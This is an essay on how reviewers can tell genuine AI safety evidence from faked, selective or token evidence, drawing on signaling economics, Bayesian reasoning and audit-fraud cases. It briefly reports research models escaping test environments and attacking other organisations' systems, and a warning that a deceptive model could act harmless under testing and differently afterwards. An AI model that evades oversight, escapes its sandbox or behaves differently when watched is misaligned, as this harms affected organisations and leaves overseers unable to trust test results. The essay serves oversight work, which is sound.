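# Which AI safety evidence is hard to fake without doing the work

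## The evidence developers offer and the ways it can be faked

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of the results. A common claim is "our tests found no dangerous biological capability". This roughly means that the developer's staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results did not worry them enough to hold the model back. Regulators, auditors, board members, customers and journalists have to judge the claim, but most of them were not there when the tests ran, and few could repeat the work.

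Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a recent version of the claim. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company rated its biological-weapons risk "Limited", meaning that Beam adds nothing material to what comparable open models already make possible. The company based the rating on four sets of biology questions, two DNA-design tasks, a test of whether Beam refuses dangerous requests, and a trial with 20 people. In the trial, ten people with no scientific education used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. They had five hours and no laboratory, and a specialist scored their plans against 14 things a workable protocol would need. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one person earned about 85%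 of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI states that the result is not statistically significant.

A company that had done almost none of this work could publish something that looked very similar. The trial's results are 20 numbers, most of them zero, and anyone could make them up. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) have published scores for other models, so a forger could pick a believable value from among them. A frank paragraph about limitations is even easier to fake. This is a description of what someone could fake, and is not an accusation of fraud against any developer, including Reflection AI.

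A forger also has to match only what honest developers normally print. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a list of what a reader needs in order to judge a chemical or biological test. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were among the most detailed of their time. None printed an example question from a benchmark. None fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none spelled out what result would have overturned the conclusion. A fake with the same gaps would have looked normal. Reflection AI describes its settings and scoring at length, but a longer description costs a forger only more writing. (The economic theory of signals offers a way to work out which additions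 would cost more than that.)

### The four documents

The most demanding of the documents is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI developer write one before a major decision such as a release. An independent party would review it, and it would then go to the decision-maker, perhaps the board or a regulator. In their sketch, the developer aims to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million, and argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause one. One branch of that argument would be that the model has no dangerous biological capability. Practice has lagged behind this sketch. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,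 Cotra (2026) wrote in September 2026 that companies were not generally making structured claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

An evaluation report gives the results of tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some reports stand alone, such as *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which was written with Meta's safety framework in mind. Its chemical and biological tests cover knowledge and experimental design, and it states plainly that this coverage is not comprehensive. Developers' own staff often write these reports, but outside groups do too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the work of one such group, a research nonprofit that takes no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. The most important readers are the people who decide whether to release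 a model. Developers' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit developers to further safeguards if a test result exceeds a threshold.

Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. A red-team report describes what they tried and what worked. Hired specialists or the developer's own staff write it, and the developer's safety team uses it to decide what to fix and whether the safeguards are ready for release. Outsiders often see only a summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes one, in which experts rated from 0 to 4 how much the model had helped them devise catastrophic scenarios. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. Mixed results like these tend to reassure readers, but a forger could invent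 them as easily as consistent ones.

That digest is part of the system card, the document most people see, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. An older, shorter form is called a model card. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, and this one runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it in-house. By the time customers, journalists, researchers and regulators read a system card, the developer has already decided to release the model. They can still decide whether to buy it, rely on it or step in.

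These documents draw on one another. Buhl and colleagues include evaluation reports and external red-team reports in the evidence for a safety case, and a system card summarizes both. A safety case can therefore contain an invented score even if its writer had no part in inventing it.

### Fabrication, selective reporting and token work

Fabrication is reporting work, data or results that never existed. For the biological claim, the developer could report that 20 novices tried and failed when it recruited nobody, or report a score for a benchmark that nobody ran.

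Selective reporting means publishing real results but leaving out the unfavorable ones. Suppose a model beats human experts on four of nine biology tests, and the developer publishes only the other five. Developers can also be selective about what they test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the paper that proposed the checklist, points to reports with results only from models that already had their safeguards on. Such a model may prove more dangerous than it looks once somebody finds a way around the safeguards. The paper also cites a case from medicine, in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

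Token work is real work done too weakly or unskilfully to support the claim. For example, a developer runs a biology test once, on a version of the model trained to refuse dangerous questions. The model refuses and scores low, and the developer presents the score as evidence that the model lacks knowledge. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering scores in some of its biology tests, so it took several scores from an earlier version without that training. A developer that skipped this step would save money and get a lower, more reassuring score.

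Developers can do token work without meaning to deceive anyone. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* makes this point about exaggerated claims in general, noting that even the people who built a model have trouble knowing how well it performs. The motive matters less to a reviewer than one might think, because a weak test supports the biological claim no better when developers run it in good faith.

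### Three questions that a reviewer must not merge

Safety evidence raises three questions, which are whether anyone did the work, whether they did it competently, and whether the developer reported all of it. Fabricated evidence fails on the first, token work on the second, and selective reporting on the third. Readers can easily treat a good answer to one question as an answer to all three, and Reflection AI's trial shows why that is a mistake.

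A reviewer could check whether the trial took place by contacting the company that recruited the participants, or Nemesys Insights, the firm that built the scoring scheme. Their confirmation would be strong evidence against fabrication, but it would not show whether the trial was any good.

A reviewer can be quite sure that the trial happened and still have doubts about how competently it was designed. Both groups had an AI model to work with, so nobody can tell whether the participant who scored 56 did so because of Kimi K3 or would have done well without it. The zeros may mean that the models give novices little help, or that five hours was too short for almost anyone to score. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help, which seems a strong conclusion to draw from 20 people and one pathogen, though the company treats the trial as only one input to its rating.

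Completeness is the hardest to check from outside. Reflection AI discloses that it excluded one participant who did not finish, and that two of Beam's 30 attempts at a DNA-design task ran out of time and were not scored. These disclosures are encouraging, but they cannot rule out an unreported trial, with a different pathogen or a longer time limit, that came out worse. A reviewer would need to know everything the developer ran to rule that out.

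Outsiders can rarely check what developers report about their own models. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. Outside evaluators are somewhat better placed, but in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

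OpenAI went further in November 2026 and brought in "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, an assessor on those terms can vouch for little beyond what OpenAI lets them see, which is one reason researchers have proposed graded levels of outside audit.

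Reporting standards don't show whether testers are competent either. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades only the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a poor test with a full write-up could score well. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted facts readers need to judge the testers, including the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

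### Genuine evidence and a wrong conclusion

Suppose the answers to all three questions are good. The conclusion can still be false, because an honest and skilled team can be wrong.

OpenAI's o3 report shows how an accurate score can hide a gain in capability. It included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, in a format where the model picks the single right answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 59%, the same as its earlier model o1, so a reader would have seen no progress in virology. Reed and colleagues report that SecureBio, the group behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead, since it stated which format it used and SecureBio published its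 recommendation of the harder one only afterwards. Checking every answer behind the 59% would not have revealed the gain.

Scoring can mislead in a similar way. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic warns that its automatic grading may pass designs that would never yield a working virus and reject approaches that might be valid, so a genuine score could be too high or too low.

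Other errors come from the model or from the timing of the test. Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and can tell a test from real use could look harmless in testing and behave differently afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

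Evidence can also be wrong by mistake. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised a passage to clarify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not all of it. That is a substantial difference to a reader judging the system. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that carried the wrong model's name. Honest teams make both large and small errors, so an error alone is poor evidence of fraud.

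Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The biological claim is weakest on the third question. "We looked and found nothing" is a null result about the tests, but readers easily take it as a finding about the model. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* mainly criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why results that often looked strong should count as signs of safety.

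A safety claim can also be true when the evidence for it is fake. A developer with a weak model could invent every figure in its biology section and still be right that the model is harmless, but the invented figures would give a reviewer no reason to believe the claim.

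## Working out what a fake would cost

Economists have studied a problem similar to the reviewer's since the 1970s. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant wants to look able. Likewise, a reviewer cannot see how carefully a developer tested its model, and careless developers want the reviewer's trust as much as careful ones do. Economists focus less on how impressive a signal looks and more on who could bear the expense or effort of sending it.

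### A signal has to cost the two types differently

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the standard model with a small numerical example. Workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer, and workers in the other are each worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive. Getting an amount of education y takes the less able workers y in money, time and effort, but takes the more able workers only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

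Nobody gains by studying past the threshold, y*, or by stopping partway, so each worker chooses either no education or y*. A less able worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and so doesn't study if y* is above 1. An abler worker gets 2 − y*/2 with education, and so studies if y* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, therefore, all the abler workers study and none of the less able ones do. At 1.5, for example, a less able worker would get 0.5 by studying and an abler worker would get 1.25, compared with 1 for either without education.

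Now suppose that education costs everyone y. Both groups gain from it if the threshold is below 1 and lose if it is above 1, so they always make the same choice and the employer learns nothing. A signal can distinguish people only if it costs the able less, which Spence calls the critical assumption of the model.

A developer's spending usually doesn't show competence either. A $10 million gift to a university safety institute costs a careless company as much as a careful one, so it shows only that the company has money and wants to be trusted. However, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites a model by Austen-Smith and Banks in which what economists call "burned money", an expense equal for everyone, can still distinguish between people because they differ in how much they gain from being believed. This helps little in AI safety, because the developer with the most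 to gain from being believed may be the one whose model is dangerous and would otherwise stay unreleased.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*. It describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it goes back on its word, and it lists four kinds:

- tying hands, such as a public promise to test models
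- sunk costs, such as a large investment in testing facilities
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of a system
- reducible costs, which a sender pays up front and can partly recover, such as work on more interpretable models

CSET is mainly interested in what a government or company intends to do next. The list works less well for judging work that a developer says it has already done. A testing facility costs about the same whether or not its owner runs good tests in it, and breaking a promise has no consequences until somebody notices. Continuing verification looks the most useful of the four, since a developer with poor tests would have to fool the verifiers repeatedly.

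Spence's paper also shows that a signal can work for one kind of job and fail for another, because its cost may fall with one ability and not with others. Similarly, a developer might prove that it employs excellent virologists without showing that it published all their results. Nor does a higher threshold necessarily help. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the workers no better, but it leaves the abler ones with 1.05 instead of 1.45. Likewise, once the fakers have given up, asking for more evidence only burdens honest developers.

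### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Much of a system card is plain assertion. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send, whether true or false, and nobody can check it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, such a message can still reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, but it conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed.

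Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a sender can credibly tell a receiver when their interests only partly align. The sender in effect reports only a rough category that contains the truth. In their best-known example, applied here to an AI model's safety, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reviewer wants to act on the true number, and the developer wants the reviewer to act as if it were 0.1 higher. The reviewer cannot believe an exact figure, because the developer would always inflate it. The developer can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3, and the reviewer then acts on the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose true number is exactly 0.3 would like the reviewer to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers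 below 0.3 prefer the low message, and those above it prefer the high one. If the developer wants the number to look at least 0.25 higher, not even this message is credible. A one-word risk rating alone is probably no more precise than the choice between "above 0.3" and "below 0.3".

The outcome is very different if the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Expecting this, the seller does best to reveal the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman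 who chooses which facts about a product to report, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

This argument applies fully to AI only if several assumptions hold, and they often don't. If they all held, readers could assume the worst about any result missing from a report. For example, a developer that did not report its model's score on a biology test would have to be hiding the worst possible score.

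The seller must be unable to lie, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that this requires antifraud laws strong enough to prevent it. Buyers must also notice when something is missing. Milgrom shows that if they can't, the seller reports his most favorable facts and withholds the rest. Reviewers of AI evidence can spot this selective reporting when a system card leaves out a well-known benchmark, but not when a developer drops a trial that nobody outside knew about.

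The seller also has to know the answer. Lecture notes from Kellogg, Northwestern University's business school, cover the case where the seller may not. Suppose half of all developers run a certain test, half of all models would fail it, and developers publish only passes. Out of 100 developers, 25 publish a pass and 75 are silent. Of those 75, 25 ran the test and failed, and 50 never ran it, half of whom would have failed. So silence should raise a reviewer's estimate that the model would fail from one half to two thirds, which is well short of certainty. The notes also point out that if sellers must disclose whatever they learn, and buyers treat an untested product as average, a seller has no reason to test. A rule that developers must publish every result could therefore discourage testing, unless it also requires them to run specific tests.

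Finally, a missing detail means little unless the developer could have disclosed it easily and safely. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that the information needed to show that an AI system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. This is especially true in biology, where a full account of a test could help an attacker. Omissions that are normal among honest developers, such as the missing example questions in all three of the reports that Reed and colleagues checked, are weak evidence. Silence should count heavily against a developer when the missing fact is one it must know and could safely state in a sentence, such as which version of the model it tested.

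Real evidence usually falls between claims that anyone can make freely and disclosures that cannot be false. Kartik treats these as two ends of one scale, set by the cost of lying. That cost can come from the risk of being checked and punished later, or from the work of falsification itself. In his model almost everyone exaggerates, and the audience knows this and discounts what it hears, so anyone who told the plain truth would look worse than they are. However high the cost of lying is in the model, some senders of different true quality still make the same top claims. A developer's most reassuring rating may therefore be the least useful to a reviewer for distinguishing between the models that receive it.

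### When faking stops paying

Kartik's two sources of cost are enough for a simple calculation. Let V be the value to the developer of being believed, c the cost of doing the work honestly and f the forging cost. Let p be the chance that somebody detects a fake, and L the penalty if they do, counting both fines and lost trust. An honest developer gains by producing the evidence if

V − c ≥ 0

A developer that has not done the work gets V only if nobody catches it, and pays f either way. Faking does not pay if

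(1 − p)V − pL − f ≤ 0

If both conditions hold, the result is separating evidence.

If a fake passes review, the developer gains V = 100, and if reviewers catch it, the developer loses L = 200, both in millions of dollars. Forging costs only f = 2 either way because the fake is mostly writing. If reviewers catch one fake in 20 (p = 0.05), faking earns an average of 95 − 10 − 2 = 83. If they catch 60%, it earns 40 − 120 − 2 = −82. The break-even point is p = (V − f)/(V + L) = 98/300, or about 0.33, so reviewers would have to catch about one fake in three to deter a developer who weighs only these gains and losses.

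Nobody knows these numbers for a real developer. The formula is more useful for showing which changes matter:

| Case | V | L | f | Detection needed to make faking unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 200 | 2 | 33% |
| Ten times as much at stake | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 83% |
| No penalty if caught | 100 | 0 | 2 | 98% |
| Much heavier penalty | 100 | 900 | 2 | 10% |
| Evidence that is expensive to forge | 100 | 200 | 60 | 13% |

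The row with no penalty fairly describes token work. A developer that ran a weak test and reported it accurately hasn't lied, so a reviewer who notices the weakness can reject the conclusion but usually has nothing to punish. The row with more at stake is also a concern, because evidence that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more valuable successor, even if the developer prepares it in exactly the same way.

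Unlike Spence's workers, whose ability is fixed at birth, a developer can choose whether to do the work. Suppose honest work costs 40, leaving the developer with 60. In the starting case, faking pays more than that when p is below about 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.33, a developer that could get a good result honestly will do the work, and one that could not will still fake it. A developer may be unable to get a good result because it lacks the skill, or because it did the work and the model turned out to be dangerous. In the latter case, it has already spent the money for testing, would earn nothing by being honest, and can leave out the bad result at almost no cost. The temptation to fake is therefore strongest when the model is dangerous, which is also when a reviewer most needs the truth.

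So far the checks have never accused an honest developer. Real checks will. Anthropic's mislabeled figures might have looked like fraud to a suspicious reader. Let q be the chance that a check wrongly condemns honest evidence. The honest developer's condition then becomes

(1 − q)V − qL − c ≥ 0

With c = 40 and the other numbers unchanged from the starting case, honest work is worthwhile only if q is at most 60/300, or 20%.

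This limits what heavy penalties can do. Suppose a check catches 35% of fakes and wrongly condemns 10% of honest work. With a penalty of 200, faking loses 7 and honesty earns 30, so developers have reason to do the work honestly. With a penalty of 900, faking loses far more, but honesty now loses 40, and careful developers would stop offering the evidence. If a check cannot tell honest work from fakes at all (p = q), no penalty can help, because a faker always does better than an honest developer by the difference between c and f.

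Brundage's main proposal would raise p. He suggests a global system of rewards for people who expose false claims that an AI project is harmless. One of his examples is a lab that deceptively chooses which model to show to outside auditors. Under such a system, any employee who knows about a fake might report it. The rewards would do much less about token work done in good faith.

### Whether an honest signal has to be expensive

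Biologists have argued over a similar question for 50 years. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that animals' signals are reliable because they are wasteful. On this view, a peacock's tail is convincing because only a strong bird can survive with such a burden. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that many biologists took as proof that Zahavi was right. In a 2020 review, Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued that Grafen's model does not support the claim about waste, and that honest signals can require little or no sacrifice from the animals that send them. The trade-off a cheat would face keeps a signal honest, and a cheat can lose a lot even when an honest animal loses little.

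The critics seem to be right, at least for a reviewer's purposes. The honest cost c is not part of the condition above that makes faking unprofitable, so a large c makes evidence scarcer without making it more trustworthy.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies the biology of signaling to AI developers. "Beneficence signaling" is Rosenstock's term for all the ways developers can convey that their technology is good for society. Thomson's gazelles leap high when they see a predator, and a slow gazelle can hardly fake the leap. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colors, but some harmless frogs have the same colors. Rosenstock regards a signal's cost and its unfakeability as two ways of looking at the same thing, since either one can limit cheating in models of cooperation.

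That may be right for designing incentives, but a reviewer choosing what evidence to ask for should consider the honest developer's work separately from the faker's. A 200-page system card takes an honest developer months of staff time, and a faker could match its prose with very little effort. An honest developer can put a reviewer in touch with the firm that recruited its test subjects by sending one email, while a developer that recruited nobody would need an accomplice at another company. The email is better evidence, though it takes less work and looks much less impressive.

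Rosenstock also warns that signals become less reliable over time. Once people reward a measure, those being measured learn to score well without having the quality it is meant to track, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They can do this without saying anything false, for example by reporting selectively. So even a well-chosen request for evidence is likely to become less useful as developers get used to it.

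### What happens when good prose becomes cheap

Until recently, a long, well-argued and specific document was at least weak evidence that someone competent had spent time on it. AI models can now write one in minutes.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models the effect with a professor who writes a recommendation letter. The student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. The professor loses 4 in effort by writing a glowing letter and nothing by writing a lukewarm one. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from a strong hire and loses 2 on a typical one.

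In equilibrium, the professor writes glowing letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones. A student with a glowing letter is therefore strong with probability 2/3, so the employer's expected gain from hiring that student is zero, and the employer does so two thirds of the time. At that rate, a glowing letter for a typical student gives the professor a payoff of 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0, so the professor has no reason to write more or fewer of them. The professor's average payoff across both kinds of student is 4/3.

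Then an AI system cuts the cost of writing a glowing letter from 4 to 1. If the employer kept hiring at the same rate, the professor would write one for every typical student. The employer can prevent this only by hiring less often, so its hiring rate for students with glowing letters drops from 2/3 to 1/6. The professor's payoff falls to 1/3, even though writing has become easier. Strong students and the professor who wants to recommend them are worse off, while the employer's expected gain stays at zero. By analogy, careful developers have their own reason to want evidence that AI can't make easier to fake.

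*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports something similar in field data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price, mostly between $30 and $250. Galdin and Silbert scored how closely each proposal engaged with the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. In 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15. Employers had good reason to value better proposals before ChatGPT, because workers who put in more effort wrote better ones and were more likely to finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, higher scores were associated with less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often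 and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied about eight months of data from the same platform around the launch of the AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailored letters and employer replies fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers turned to workers' past records instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favor established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed, so the harm in Galdin and Silbert's simulation may appear slowly or be smaller in practice.

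A developer's reputation is of some use to a reviewer who has stopped trusting system cards. Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, but a large AI developer releases models often, and a scandal would hurt its next several releases. Still, a good reputation is evidence about past work, and a new developer that has done excellent work does not have one yet.

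AI does not always give fakers an advantage. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright ran experiments in hiring and startup investing and found that applicants' access to ChatGPT lowered evaluators' accuracy by 4 to 9%. In their model, however, accuracy can also rise, depending on how much AI helps experts compared with non-experts. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but the gains were in standardized passages that mattered little to recruiters.

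The lesson is to ask for safety evidence that AI makes easier to produce only for developers that did the work. A careful developer can use AI to run more tests and organize its records, so c falls. For a written summary, f falls just as fast, and probably faster. The analogy with job applications has limits, since a worker spends a couple of minutes on a proposal and a system card contains measurements as well as prose. But the fluent explanation in a system card now deserves about as much weight as a fluent cover letter.

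### How far one item should move a reviewer

Few real items of evidence perfectly separate true claims from false ones, so a reviewer needs a way to measure how strongly an item supports a claim. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, the reviewer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the odds after seeing the evidence. A glowing letter from the professor has a ratio of 2, because every strong student gets one and so do half of the typical students. It turns even odds that a student is strong into odds of 2 to 1.

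In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer did or did not run the trial it describes. The developer then publishes a polished account. If 95% of developers that had run the trial would publish one, and 90% of those that had not, the ratio of the two is 1.06, and the reviewer's confidence that the trial was run should rise from 50% to 51%. Then the recruiting firm confirms that it supplied the participants. If that would happen in 90% of real cases and 5% of fake ones, the ratio is 18, and this confirmation alone would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 95%. Milgrom calls evidence neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and no amount of neutral evidence should change anyone's confidence.

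The ratio also shows why a missing item is often weaker evidence than a present one. Suppose 30% of developers that ran a trial would publish full transcripts, and 1% of those that didn't run one would manage to forge them. Transcripts then have a ratio of 30, which makes them strong evidence that the trial was run. Their absence has a ratio of 70/99, or about 0.7, which lowers a 50% probability that the trial was run only to about 41%.

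Each ratio applies to only one claim. The recruiting firm's confirmation has a ratio of 18 for the claim that the trial took place, but close to 1 for the claims that the developer designed it well and reported everything it ran.

Reviewers can badly overestimate the strength of evidence when they combine items that depend on each other. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, multiply to 59,049, which would settle almost any question. But if the ten pieces are a safety case, a system card, several evaluation reports and some blog posts, all from one developer and based on the same test results, multiplying is valid only if each ratio takes the earlier items into account. The second document's ratio then depends on how likely that document is given that the first exists and the claim is false. A developer that invented a result for its evaluation report will almost certainly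 repeat it in the system card, so the second document's ratio is close to 1. If the first document has a ratio of 3 and each of the other nine has a ratio of 1.1, the total is about 7.

The combined ratio also has a ceiling. If the developer fakes the whole set and keeps it consistent in 5% of the cases where the work was never done, the probability of seeing the full set when the claim is false is at least 5%. The combined ratio then can't exceed 20, however many documents that developer provides.

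More documents give a forger more chances to make a mistake. A reviewer who compares them line by line may find a participant count that changes or a date that cannot be right, which raises p. But AI makes it easier to keep a long fake consistent, so this advantage is probably shrinking. In the example, one more item with a ratio of 3, from someone who has no obligation to the developer and did not rely on its results, would add more than the developer's last nine documents combined.

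## Who delivers the evidence: lessons from audit fraud

To check that a company has the cash it reports, a financial auditor sends the company's bank a form asking for the balance. A bank officer fills it in, signs it and sends it straight back to the auditor. This procedure, called confirmation, should be hard to fake because the reply is meant to bypass the company. In some large frauds, the replies passed through the company anyway, and the auditors failed to notice for years.

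### Confirmations that went through the wrong hands

In July 2012, Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker based in Iowa, told its industry supervisor, the National Futures Association (NFA), that it held more than $220 million of customers' money in a bank account. It actually held about $5.1 million, according to a complaint filed by the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2012).

The forger was the firm's sole owner. In a confession that prosecutors quoted when they charged him, he said he had made false bank statements with Photoshop, Excel, scanners and ordinary printers. The CFTC (2013), in its case against the firm's outside auditor, describes how he also faked the bank's confirmations. The auditor let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and address the envelope. She then mailed it herself, as an auditor should, but it went to a post office box that the owner secretly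 controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature and returned the form with the false balance on it. Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*, which relies on unnamed people close to the case, reports that the NFA's letters to the bank went to a post office box too.

So the forgery required little more than a rented post office box and some careful work with office software. The CFTC alleged that money had been missing since at least February 2010, and the owner confessed to nearly 20 years of forgery. The auditor worked alone and, the CFTC found, lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker. But a better-qualified auditor who sent the request to the same address would have received the same forged reply.

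The scheme collapsed when the NFA pressed the owner to let it confirm balances electronically, directly with the bank. He resisted for months, which made the NFA suspicious, according to one of Fox Business's sources. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* reports that he gave in under pressure. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving a note that admitted the fraud. The direct check apparently exposed the fraud before it returned any figures, because he knew he couldn't fake the bank's reply.

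The founder of the company that runs the electronic service told Accounting Today that resistance to it is a red flag for fraud. He has a product to sell, and honest firms also resist new systems because of the cost or inconvenience. Resistance proves little by itself, but it is a good reason for a reviewer to insist on a direct check.

Peregrine's auditor was a one-person practice, but much the same thing happened at Satyam Computer Services, a large Indian outsourcing company audited by Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the world's biggest accounting firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported in April 2011 that Satyam's managers had created more than 6,000 false invoices between 2003 and 2008, and had forged bank statements to show that customers had paid them. Satyam's accounts came to include over $1 billion in cash and related balances that did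 not exist. Making roughly 1,000 invoices a year took real work, but not much for a fabrication of that size.

The SEC found that the auditors routinely let clients control the sending and return of bank confirmations and rarely followed up with the banks. It described this as a failure across the affiliates' practice, well beyond the Satyam audits. The affiliates paid the SEC $6 million without admitting or denying the findings. The audit firm did not uncover the fraud, which Satyam's chairman confessed to in a letter in January 2009.

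### What makes a channel independent

In both cases the auditors had what looked like an independent channel, meaning a route by which evidence reaches the reviewer without passing through the party being judged. A reviewer can test such a route by following the question out and the answer back:

- Who chose the person to ask, and who supplied the address?
- Who delivered the question?
- Does the person who answered know the fact first-hand, and what would they lose by lying?
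- Who brought the answer back?

Peregrine's auditor sent the confirmation request herself, but to an address the client had supplied. Satyam's auditors let the client deliver both the requests and the replies. Losing control of the address or of delivery in either direction can be enough to let a forgery through, because a forger who intercepts the letter can write the reply.

A truly independent channel makes a fake more expensive and more likely to fail. Peregrine's owner would have needed an accomplice at the bank, who would want payment, would risk prison and might later confess. In the earlier invented example, forging cost $2 million, reviewers caught 5% of fakes, and faking earned an average of $83 million. If an accomplice raises the forging cost to $60 million but the chance of detection stays at 5%, faking still earns $25 million. If the forging cost stays at $2 million but the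 chance of detection rises to 30%, faking earns $8 million. With both changes it loses $50 million, so an independent channel can deter a fraud that neither change would stop alone.

The penalty was a much weaker deterrent at Peregrine. The owner was sentenced to 50 years in prison and ordered to repay more than $215 million, but the prospect of a long sentence had not stopped him while detection seemed unlikely. Once the money was gone, he had to choose at each new audit between forging again and confessing. A developer that has exaggerated its safety work on one model may face a milder version of this choice with the next.

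If an AI developer introduces a reviewer by email to the firm that recruited its test subjects, the developer has chosen the address the reviewer writes to, which was also the weakness of Peregrine's envelope. The reviewer should instead find the firm in a public register, write to the address listed there, and ask how many people the firm supplied and on what dates. An open question is better than "Can you confirm that you supplied 20 people?", since a careless respondent may just agree.

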